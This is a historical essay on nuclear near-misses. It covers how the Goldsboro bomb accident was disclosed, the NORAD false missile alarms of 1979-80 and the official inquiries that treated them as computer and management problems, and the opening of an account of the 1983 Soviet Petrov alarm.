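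Jones's opinion was better evidence than any of the earlier accounts. Nuclear weapons safety was his job, he wrote for colleagues and not for the public, and he accepted the main claim even though he was trying to find fault with Lapp. He also judged whether the last safeguard could be trusted, rather than only counting the ones that had failed. Critics of the earlier accounts could say that Lapp had his numbers wrong, that Ellsberg had become an opponent of government policy, and that McNamara was recalling a technical matter from two decades before.

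The time from event to disclosure depends on which fact one has in mind:

| Fact | Officials knew | The public could know | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomber had crashed with two hydrogen bombs | January 1961 | January 1961 | Hours |
| Part of one bomb was missing | Early 1961 | March 1961, after a denial | Weeks |
| One bomb had gone through most of its firing sequence | By February 1961 | 1962, from Lapp, with errors | Under two years |
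| The same, with a correct list of components | By February 1961 | 2000, from Hansen | 39 years |
| Sandia's safety supervisor thought one switch had prevented a catastrophe | October 1969 | September 2013 | 44 years |

Goldsboro's disclosure lag was under two years if it ends with the first public account of how serious the event was. The more familiar figure of 52 years applies only if that account must come from an official document. The difference mattered considerably to the public in the 1960s, because Lapp had made an alarming claim, the Air Force had said there was no danger, and the evidence that could have settled the matter was secret.

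The memo did not end the argument. Wellerstein noticed that many people online still assumed the danger was exaggerated, preferring their general impression to a classified assessment by a relevant expert. Eight years later, Newcott wrote in National Geographic that the government's original assurance, that the bomb had never come close to exploding, was "probably correct". A retired Air Force historian told him that "the safety mechanisms worked". Newcott's conclusion is hard to defend, since he also reports that the bomb went through all but one of its steps. The historian's remark is true of the last switch, but it does not address Jones's worry about the next crash.

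### Did anyone demand a change of policy?

In 1961 the only organised local response on record supported the Air Force. Within a day of the crash, Radio Moscow had claimed that one of the bombs had exploded and that residents were "incensed". The Goldsboro Kiwanis Club, a civic organisation, wrote a rebuttal for broadcast on Radio Free Europe, saying that the town believed more strongly than ever that the Air Force was "a good friend and neighbor". The base was a major source of jobs, and hundreds of people attended the dead airmen's funerals. Some residents feared that their water was contaminated, but tests that found no contamination could calm that fear. Nobody seems to have asked publicly whether bombers should be flying over North Carolina with assembled hydrogen bombs. Outside the region the crash was a minor story, and even a brief grounding of every B-52 received little coverage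 that year, according to The Debrief.

Lapp's book came out while SAC was still flying airborne alert, so that question was still open. Histories of the accident don't describe any hearing or campaign prompted by the book. Advocates could do little with the claim, because it came from one physicist, the Air Force contradicted it, and nobody outside government could check it.

In 2013 the evidence was much stronger, but there was less to demand. The Los Angeles Times and NPR reports mentioned no call for a hearing or a new law. Schlosser proposed that a country that keeps nuclear weapons should spend whatever it takes to make them safe. Wellerstein expected this to appeal to nobody in American politics at the time, because the left wanted neither the weapons nor their modernisation and the right did not want to talk about safety. The only organised group ready to use such a story was in diplomacy,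 where campaigners were then arguing against nuclear weapons because of their human consequences. Jones's finding that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert had come too late to influence that practice, because SAC had ended airborne alert the year before he wrote it.

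## What happened in the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980?

Newspapers reported the worst of the NORAD false alarms within days, whereas the most alarming details of the Goldsboro accident took years to come out. Between October 1979 and June 1980, senior officers joined four emergency calls about apparent missile attacks on North America, none of them real. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) gave the main public account in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after investigating for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Secret memos released much later add a good deal to it. Some are from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, and others are from Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

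### From the sensors to the command posts

The main radars that backed up the warning satellites were PAVE PAWS, which watched for missiles launched from submarines off the east and west coasts, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which watched for land-based missiles.

Four command posts used this information: NORAD's own in Colorado, SAC's in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS fed all four directly. Every other sensor fed only NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and sent the results to the other three posts. A duty officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's display of a submarine-launched attack against one that came directly from the sensors, but he depended on NORAD for data from the BMEWS radars.

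NORAD also sent a message over these lines continuously, so that the other posts would know the lines were working. Until June 1980 the message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go.

### Three levels of emergency call

A missile display conference linked the duty officers at the four posts and lasted until NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If he thought an attack was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order first steps to help forces survive. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater gave these counts:

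| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers thus sorted out harmless signals several times a day. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, and other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like one. The monthly rate of routine conferences nearly tripled between 1979 and the first half of 1980, and the senators did not explain why.

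The routine conferences all began with something a sensor had detected or with a change to the sensors. Computers and communications equipment could also generate false messages. NORAD kept no records of these before June 1980, but its spokesmen estimated that there were two or three a year. The alarms that reached the newspapers came from this kind of equipment failure.

Official accounts disagree about how many threat assessment conferences were held. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the congressional audit agency, lists five, the fifth on 6 June 1980. The fifth is probably a mistake, because Odom wrote that day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that officers had kept the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference. Such conferences had also been held before 1979. In *Daily Report Item* (1978), Odom told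 Brzezinski that a computer mistake had caused one in June 1978, the third that year.

### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically passed the warning to other command centres. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles. NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false and began the procedures for responding to a mass missile raid. The Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference.

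*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as unmistakably that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The pattern was convincing because someone had designed it to resemble such an attack. But officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that other information did not fit, according to a memo by Brown that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars, also working normally, detected none. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

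By then the military had begun to react. NORAD launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defence secretary aboard.

Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had been ordered to raise its alert. Brown's version is the better evidence, even though he was defending the warning system, because he was writing to the president in secret less than two weeks after the event.

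According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), technicians were using an attack simulation to test NORAD's computers when it somehow crossed into the regular display. NORAD had requested a separate computer for such tests but was turned down for lack of funds. Press reports wrongly blamed a staff member for loading a training tape into the wrong computer.

Nobody fully explained how the test data got into the live warning system. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault, and NORAD later admitted that it could not reproduce the failure. Yet Brown had told Carter in November 1979 that a new rule on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible.

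### May and June 1980: 2s in place of zeros

The next failure first appeared on 28 May 1980 and lasted six seconds. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same time the display at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. The numbers vanished before anybody acted on them, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The public did not learn of this alarm until 2012.

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, puts the new number at 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, where the staff saw no launches, but within two minutes of the first indication SAC's duty controller ordered the alert crews to go to their bombers and tankers and start the engines. His instructions at the time were to do so on any indication of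 an attack, because the aircraft would have only minutes to escape.

The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Then the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false number, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the duty officer there convened a missile display conference. Soon a display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already hit their targets.

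According to Hart and Goldwater, staff at all the command posts were already convinced that the data were false. The Pentagon duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But this kind of conference set off its own precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The president's command aircraft taxied into position at Andrews but remained on the ground. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false number, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

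NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and it recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. A program engineers had installed to catch the fault did not identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly said it had no confidence in the numbers, and the call went no higher than a missile display conference. SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

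The false numbers differed from one command post to another:

| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Fort Ritchie | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | None recorded | 9,000 | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then apparently 220 | None recorded | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | None |

Investigators traced the fault to a communications multiplexer, a small computer that put NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. A failing integrated circuit in the multiplexer replaced some of the zeros with 2s in the message sent continuously to check the lines. The posts that received errors and the numbers affected varied at random. Because the message had the format of an attack warning, the other posts' equipment displayed the 2s as missiles.

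NORAD's own screens got their information by another route, so they never showed the false missiles. NORAD also could not see what it was transmitting, so its staff could truthfully tell SAC that they saw no attack while their equipment was sending SAC a warning of one.

The circuit cost 46 cents and had worn out, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. This explanation is incomplete, because neither the senators nor Brown explained how stray 2s produced displays of 9,000 and 6. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

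### Two alarms that began with the sensors

In the other two threat assessment conferences, the computers were relaying something a sensor had actually detected. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon centre connected Odom to a call about a missile that a submarine had apparently launched off the West Coast. One of the three radars there, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, indicated with "high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

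He thought the Pentagon duty officer should technically have started a NUCFLASH call, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) lists this as a separate type of call, so the senators' three levels were a simplification. The duty officer considered making one but held back because no second radar confirmed the track. The predicted time of impact then passed and nothing hit.

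Hart and Goldwater stated that the radar had picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, however, Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object a less probable cause. He added that the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile, and that the cause might remain unknown indefinitely. Later investigators may have settled the question, but the senators cited no evidence that they had.

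The conference that official lists date to 15 March 1980 took place on the evening of 14 March, Washington time. It concerned real missiles that Soviet submarines had launched near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. Early in a missile's flight, the warning system can predict only a range of possible impact points, called a threat fan. Odom (1980) explained in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, and the president's command aircraft began to roll. Five minutes later, officers established that the missiles had come down on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and ended the call. Odom thought convening it had been prudent.

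### How officers recognised the errors

Air Force personnel told Senate investigators that officers had reason to distrust the numbers in June 1980 because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. Brown wrote that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

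The simulation of November 1979 was more dangerous in this respect because its attack followed a sensible plan, so officers had little reason to doubt the numbers alone. They had to rely on the blank sensor displays, which were good evidence of a false alarm because two independent kinds of sensor were unlikely to miss the same large attack.

Checking with the sensors works best when the computers report an attack that no sensor has detected. In the October alarm, the Mount Hebo radar itself was wrong, and officers could not expect a false report of one missile to produce the obvious contradictions that a false report of 1,400 would. The lack of confirmation from a second radar helped reassure them, but part of the reassurance came only when the missile failed to arrive. If it had been real, it would by then have been too late to respond before impact. A missile landing in the sea would not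 have destroyed anything, and one missile was an unlikely way to begin a nuclear war. But the little-known October alarm is more worrying than the June ones as a test of how quickly officers could identify an error.

### Did Brzezinski get a call at 3 a.m.?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later defence secretary. He retells Brzezinski's account in a passage of his 1996 memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He waited for confirmation and told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its aircraft. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead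 within half an hour. One minute before he meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Gates's account is second-hand, undated, and was published some sixteen years after the events. In 2012 the Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November. The hour fits June better, because a press report from November 1979, listed as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), put that month's alarm in the "morning", an odd word for 3 a.m. The numbers also fit June better, because SAC's display went from 200 missiles to 2,020 in that alarm.

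But a desperate call on 3 June is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. Odom normally joined when officers convened a threat assessment conference. That night they did so more than twelve minutes into the alarm, after the command posts had concluded that the data were false, so he would have had little reason to report an all-out attack.

Odom's notes give further reason to doubt the story. In one that the National Security Archive published in 2020, he wrote of the 3 June conference, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". His notes on these alarms usually went to Brzezinski. If this one did too, the remark is strange, because Odom would have been writing to someone he had woken a few hours earlier with news of a nuclear attack. His October 1979 note to Brzezinski doesn't support the story either, since it says that Odom could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line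 but had not.

The date of the call to Brzezinski bears on whether officials misled the public. In November 1979 the Pentagon told reporters that the alarm had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. In 2012 the Archive interpreted this statement as an attempt to conceal the call. If there was no such call that day, the officials may have been telling the truth.

Brzezinski may have had a frightening call on another night, or Gates may have combined several incidents. The story is too uncertain to show that Carter came within a minute of hearing that an attack was under way. Odom's experience on 3 October is much better documented because he wrote it down the same day.

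## Why did Washington treat the false alarms as a computer problem?

Newspapers reported the alarm of 9 November 1979 within two days and the alarm of 3 June 1980 within three. The alarms therefore had the prompt publicity that the near-explosion at Goldsboro lacked. Two senators investigated, a House subcommittee held hearings, and congressional auditors repeatedly examined NORAD over the next decade. But the investigators mostly asked about computers: which part had failed, who had chosen it and under what law. Neither the Senate's report nor the auditors' main report on the alarms raised the question of whether American forces should be so ready to act on a warning.

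### What the Pentagon told reporters

In November 1979 test software reached NORAD's live display by a route that nobody could reproduce. This was more worrying than a careless employee, because it was hard to be sure the problem had been fixed. But reporters heard that month that someone had loaded the wrong tape, a story that was easy to understand and implied an easy remedy.

Officials also told the press that the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify anyone senior. This may have been true, given the doubts about Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call, but it troubled Senator Gary Hart. When he visited NORAD that December, he asked why nobody had informed the president. According to the National Security Archive, the briefers replied that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

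Coverage of the June 1980 alarms was fuller. The New York Times reported that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert and that submarine crews had received word of the warning, details missing from the Pentagon's fact sheet. The reporters didn't know that the president's command aircraft had taxied into position, or that a similar false warning had appeared on 28 May.

The Times ran its story under the headline "Missile Alerts Traced to 46¢ Item". In its press release the day before, the Pentagon had been more cautious, expressing "high confidence" that an integrated circuit was to blame. The outside experts it consulted thought this highly probable. The following May, Richard DeLauer, the new under secretary of defence for research and engineering, brought a duplicate of the circuit board to a congressional hearing and stated the cause without qualification. "It was a failure of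 a chip," he testified, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981).

DeLauer had some basis for this, because a contractor had by then identified the chip as the cause. But a bad chip could produce a false attack warning only because NORAD tested its lines with messages formatted as attack warnings. The Pentagon also acknowledged "faulty message design," but that was a less compelling story than a bad 46-cent chip.

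### A complaint from Moscow

Soviet leaders also read about the false alarm in American newspapers. On 13 or 14 November 1979, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a private message from Leonid Brezhnev, the general secretary of the Communist Party. In *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, Brezhnev (1979) was willing to accept that the error had been unforeseen, but he called a false signal of nuclear attack "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it.

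He was especially concerned by reports that top American leaders had not known about the warning at the time. This detail had reassured American readers, but from Moscow it could look as if the American military had begun to react to a supposed Soviet attack without its political leaders knowing.

In a draft reply, Pentagon officials called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable", insisted that American forces were under reliable control, and suggested that complaining about the incident did not help the cause of peace. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, objected in a memo of 16 November that the National Security Archive has published. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was "a complacency" about handling them "that disturbs me". He didn't think it sensible to look for hidden political purposes in Brezhnev's message, and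 asked whether Americans would not worry about a Soviet false alert that sent a dozen planes into the air. He had also noticed that the standard procedure did not provide for telling the Secretary of State about an all-out attack.

Shulman was right that such alerts were not rare. Six weeks earlier, Colonel Odom had been on the call about a missile supposedly heading for the Oregon coast. There was some complacency in Odom's own office. On 21 November he forwarded Harold Brown's explanation of the November alarm and advised that Carter should have a chance to read the full version, "if only for the record".

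A line drawn through the text of Shulman's memo suggests that it may never have reached Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Vance then approved the harsh version of the reply by accident. He reportedly disliked it but did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December, a mid-level official handed it to the Soviet embassy. The Soviets answered two weeks later that they had written out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

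American officials were touchy because NATO was due to decide on 12 December whether to station new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe, and doubts about American control of nuclear weapons could have turned votes against the missiles. The Soviet news agency TASS was already commenting on the alarm. In a memo that the State Department has since published, Odom suggested a response to Brezhnev that would "preempt this Soviet campaign". Vance (1979), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, instructed American diplomats to brief the allies before Moscow could raise the subject again, and to explain that the procedures for evaluating the warning had proved "effective, fast and correct". That was a fair description of the evaluation, but the briefing also wrongly attributed the launch of the fighters to an earlier alert.

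NATO approved the missiles on schedule. Only a small group knew that the Soviet leader had complained, so the public debate lacked the strongest available evidence that a false alarm in Colorado could worry Moscow.

### Brown's "human safeguards"

After the June 1980 alarms, Brown told Carter that there would be more. The automated parts of the system might occasionally produce "ambiguous or misleading indications", he wrote in a memo that Time magazine later quoted. But he saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of them. The "human safeguards", as he called them, were the people who read the computers' output and checked it against the sensors. Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance, gave Dobrynin the same answer that June when the ambassador asked about the alerts.

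Brown's argument fits what happened, since in each of the computer alarms officers recognised within minutes that something was wrong. However, "no chance" is a much stronger claim than a handful of successes can support. Part of the human response was also nearly automatic, because SAC's duty controller was following standing instructions when he sent the crews to their aircraft.

The argument also left out how the Soviets might respond. Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert, set off by mistake, might show up on Soviet warning screens and start a chain reaction. One unnamed official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." The United States could retrain its own duty officers but could do little about Soviet ones, and Brown did not address the problem in his memos to Carter.

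### The Hart–Goldwater verdict

On 20 June 1980, Senator John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, asked Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate. Hart was a Democrat from Colorado, where NORAD has its headquarters, and Goldwater was a conservative Republican from Arizona. Their report came out on 9 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that no one could say the country had been "close to unleashing nuclear war". They wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly" because people had correctly judged the false data that the machines produced. They also defended SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines, since a nuclear mission would have required many further steps, all under senior civilian and military control.

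The verdict is narrower than later writers have suggested. It covers only the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980, when the false numbers made no sense, and not the November 1979 alarm, when they looked like a real attack. It also relies heavily on what the Air Force and the Pentagon told the senators and their staff.

The senators were seriously worried that the officers might respond too little. They noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after everyone had agreed the data were false. They wondered whether officers hunting for a computer fault would have recognised a real attack if one had followed the false data. They doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and asked whether the training gave controllers enough practice in using their judgement.

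Most of the senators' recommendations dealt with management. Several Air Force commands now shared the warning system. SAC ran the sensors, another command ran the communications, a third bought new equipment, and NORAD's commander interpreted the results. The senators traced this arrangement to the shrinking of air defence over the previous ten years and to pressure, much of it from Congress, to cut headquarters staff. They wanted the Secretary of Defense to study putting the resources under one commander. They also wanted the officers who judged whether an attack was under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it.

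Hart and Goldwater also criticized the law on buying computers. NORAD had to follow the same rules as an office buying payroll computers, and an upgrade usually took five to seven years. The system in use had been conceived in 1968 and came on line in 1979. They recommended exempting missile warning from the normal rules.

### Was the purchasing law to blame?

The law was the Brooks Act of 1965, named after Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, who now chaired the House committee that oversaw it. In December 1980 he asked GAO to review the alarms, complaining that a Senate report had implied that the purchasing process was a primary cause. In fact, the senators had blamed the process for obsolete equipment but never claimed that the process had caused the false alarms.

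GAO replied in May 1981 that it could document no connection between the law and NORAD's problems. NORAD's computer programme was five years late, and the auditors compared its timetable with that of a typical upgrade:

| Stage | Typical upgrade | NORAD's programme |
|---|---|---|
| From request to contract | 34 months | 34 months |
| From contract to first operation | 30 months | 121 months |
| Total | 64 months | 155 months |

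The purchase had taken no longer than usual. GAO gave two reasons for the delay that followed. Four Air Force offices had managed eight contractors with nobody properly in charge, and in 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force had made NORAD use a standard military computer that was not designed for NORAD's work. NORAD's staff then had to write complicated extra software to make the machines respond quickly enough. By 1978 the computers' lack of capacity had forced NORAD to put off meeting 49 specific warning requirements.

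GAO treated the false alarms as a separate matter and blamed them on procedural errors and poor software design. It called these failures preventable. After November 1979 the Air Force built a separate $16 million facility for testing software. NORAD's earlier request had been refused for budget reasons, not because of the Brooks Act.

Readers may reasonably question GAO's audit, since it cleared a law at the request of Brooks, the man the law was named after. GAO had little time, did most of its work at NORAD's headquarters, and examined the purchasing rules only as far as it needed to answer him. But it had reached the same diagnosis in 1978, before the alarms and before Brooks asked. In *Missile System Review* (1981), its testimony to his subcommittee on 19 May, GAO went further and attributed NORAD's computer troubles mainly to "poor planning and management". It added that nobody had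 acted effectively on its earlier warnings and that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first big false alarm.

DeLauer, who had been confirmed two weeks earlier, appeared the next day. He agreed that the purchasing process had not caused the alarms and that GAO had its facts right, but he spent much of his time arguing for faster purchasing. Brooks replied that the delays came from the Pentagon's own paperwork. He said one request for permission to buy a computer had needed 135 signatures, and he called this "a miserable system". The Pentagon later corrected the figure, saying that 168 people had handled the request.

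### Ten more years of audits

The hearings kept the subject in the news for a while. In June 1981 Hanson reported for Reuter, in *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, on a leaked GAO draft about the wider military computer network. Officials told him that lightning had once knocked out every computer at Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters, for more than an hour. The Pentagon called the criticism exaggerated and pointed to its back-up computers. In March 1982 Brooks's committee published its own findings. The committee described the system's deficiencies as severe and potentially catastrophic, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'*.

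These frightening words describe a system that might miss or delay a real warning as much as one that might issue a false one. They could alarm members of Congress who feared a surprise attack as much as those who feared an accidental war, and both groups could support buying better equipment.

In 1981 NORAD expected to replace its main computers by 1988, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) put the date at 1992 or later. It also found that false events "have not stopped" and found no sign of the quarterly progress reports Congress had recommended. By mid-1989, after nearly eight years of work on five modernisation programmes, no phase of any was operational, according to GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989). The Air Force then combined the five into one programme, reported a cost of $1.58 billion, and promised completion by 1996. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991) estimated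 that the cost would be at least $360 million higher.

The 1991 auditors also complained that no single manager had authority over the whole warning system. Hart and Goldwater had raised much the same problem more than ten years earlier. Congress and the auditors had kept paying attention to NORAD, but even the management problem they had chosen to concentrate on was still not fixed.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of nuclear command systems, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. The persistence of "false events" therefore does not mean that alarms like those of 1979–80 continued.

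### Why computers?

The alarms competed with a great deal of other news. Iranian students had seized the American embassy in Tehran five days before the November alarm, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. On 26 December, Brzezinski (1979) told Carter in *Reflections on Soviet intervention in Afghanistan* that they faced a regional crisis, and both Iran and Afghanistan were on the agenda for that week's meeting. The alarm of 3 June 1980 came in the early hours of the last big day of presidential primaries. Ronald Reagan, Carter's opponent that autumn, argued that the United States had become militarily weak. Failing warning computers fit that argument and were a reason to spend more on defence.

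Other news can explain why the alarms got less attention, but not why the attention they did get went mostly to equipment and management. Kingdon's idea that a remedy usually exists before a policy window opens fits the case well. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, the Air Force disliked the purchasing rules, and GAO had made its recommendations in 1978. Brzezinski had visited NORAD in August 1978 and told Carter that command and communications needed significant improvement. The State Department's historians write that the false alarms intensified this concern. When the Pentagon treated the test facility as urgent, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months.

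The committees' responsibilities also encouraged them to treat the false alarms as a computer problem. Brooks's committee oversaw the government's computer purchases, so it investigated how the computers involved had been bought. Birkland noticed that Congress responded similarly to the Columbine shooting, acting on the causes it could legislate on.

Taking bombers and missiles off high alert, a different kind of remedy, had no comparable backer in the official inquiries. Détente, the easing of relations with Moscow, might have made such a change thinkable, but it was collapsing. Officials who feared a Soviet first strike also saw quick reaction as protection, so they would have seen a proposal to slow it down as a new danger.

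### The freeze movement and *WarGames*

Opponents of nuclear weapons did cite the alarms. The freeze movement of the early 1980s wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Many of its supporters read Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which briefly mentions the alarms as examples of how technology could fail. But a freeze would have left the existing warning computers and alert crews in place, so the alarms illustrated the general danger without giving the movement a specific demand.

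Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which a group of researchers in California started in 1981, also saw the false alarms as a computer problem. But its members argued that better computers would not solve it, because nobody could make computer systems reliable enough to trust in a nuclear crisis.

The film *WarGames* (1983) is often credited with influencing federal policy on computer security. In it, a teenager dials into a NORAD computer and starts a simulated war that officers mistake for a Soviet attack, much like the real false alarm of November 1979. Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan saw the film at Camp David in June 1983 and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like it could happen. Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive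 on the security of government computers and communications.

Kaplan's story that the film prompted the review is plausible, although government specialists had worried about break-ins since the 1960s and the directive took fifteen months to appear. The directive dealt with spies and intruders. They had not caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980, so better protection against hackers would not have prevented them.

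### Did the system work?

Defenders of the American nuclear posture still cite the senators' verdict. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, the defence consultant Peter Huessy uses it against William Perry, a former defence secretary who wants to retire the land-based missiles partly because of the danger of false warnings. Huessy thinks the claims of a near-miss are greatly exaggerated. He points out that no missile attack conference, the level that includes the president, had ever taken place. He also says that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, and that the United States would in almost any case absorb a strike before deciding how to respond.

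He is right about the missile attack conference, at least up to 1980. But he also writes that officers never convened a "threat conference", which seems to conflict with the four threat assessment conferences in the report he is reviewing. He also applies the senators' conclusion to 1979 as well as 1980, which their wording does not support.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the alarms were symptoms of a badly designed command system. He argues that a false warning could have turned out worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials who blame a cheap chip or a careless employee avoid learning about the organisation they run.

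The coincidence that worried him was plausible, because Soviet submarines had fired four real missiles in the exercise of 15 March 1980. If NORAD's faulty circuit had failed during that exercise instead of in June, SAC would have seen hundreds of false missiles on one display and real launches detected by the sensors on another. Officers could still have noticed that the sensors had detected only four missiles, not 200, but they would not have had the blank sensor displays that reassured them in June.

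Hart and Goldwater were right that the June alarms were a long way from causing a war. The claim that "the total system worked properly" is harder to accept. NORAD could not see the messages it was sending, and it tested software on the computers that would have to warn of a real attack, even though its own officers had identified this testing as a problem. The officers did well, but they had to correct errors that the system's design had made likely.

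Blair's criticism concerns what would have happened if they had taken longer. He argued that an option to launch missiles while under attack became part of American war plans in the late 1970s and weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Huessy replies in effect that the United States does not rely on such a launch. Both can be right, because a plan may contain an option that nobody intends to use. A president who believed a large attack was on its way would still have had only minutes to decide whether to launch. The senators' report defends SAC for starting the bombers' engines, which the crews could shut down again, but it does not discuss the president's decision about missiles, which nobody could have recalled.

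## Why did the Petrov alarm of 1983 stay unknown until the 1990s?

Unlike the NORAD alarms, the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 appeared in no newspaper at the time. The first published account came in December 1992, a year after the Soviet Union broke up, and few people noticed it until about 1998. State secrecy explains the first nine years of obscurity but not the next six, when anyone could read the story in Russian and, from 1993, in English.

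### The satellites and the officer who watched them

The Soviet Union built the Oko ("eye") satellites to watch the American missile fields because they could give perhaps 30 minutes of warning, while Soviet radars might give 15. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes nine satellites in long elliptical orbits, taking turns to watch. The system had joined the Soviet command network only in 1983.

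Sunlight reflected from the earth can resemble rocket exhaust on a satellite's infrared sensor. The designers therefore had the satellites view the missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a long stretch of air would absorb much of the reflected light.

High clouds could defeat this arrangement, because little air lies above them. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields so that clouds acted as mirrors. Forden and his co-authors think this happened above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana as the satellite Cosmos 1382 neared the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up. They call this a guess, and they did not establish that there were high clouds over Malmstrom at the time. Popular accounts often repeat the guess as the finding of a Soviet investigation.

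That night, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellites' data. Its staff had to judge whether a warning was genuine and report to the main early-warning command centre. Petrov had no missiles and no authority to launch any.

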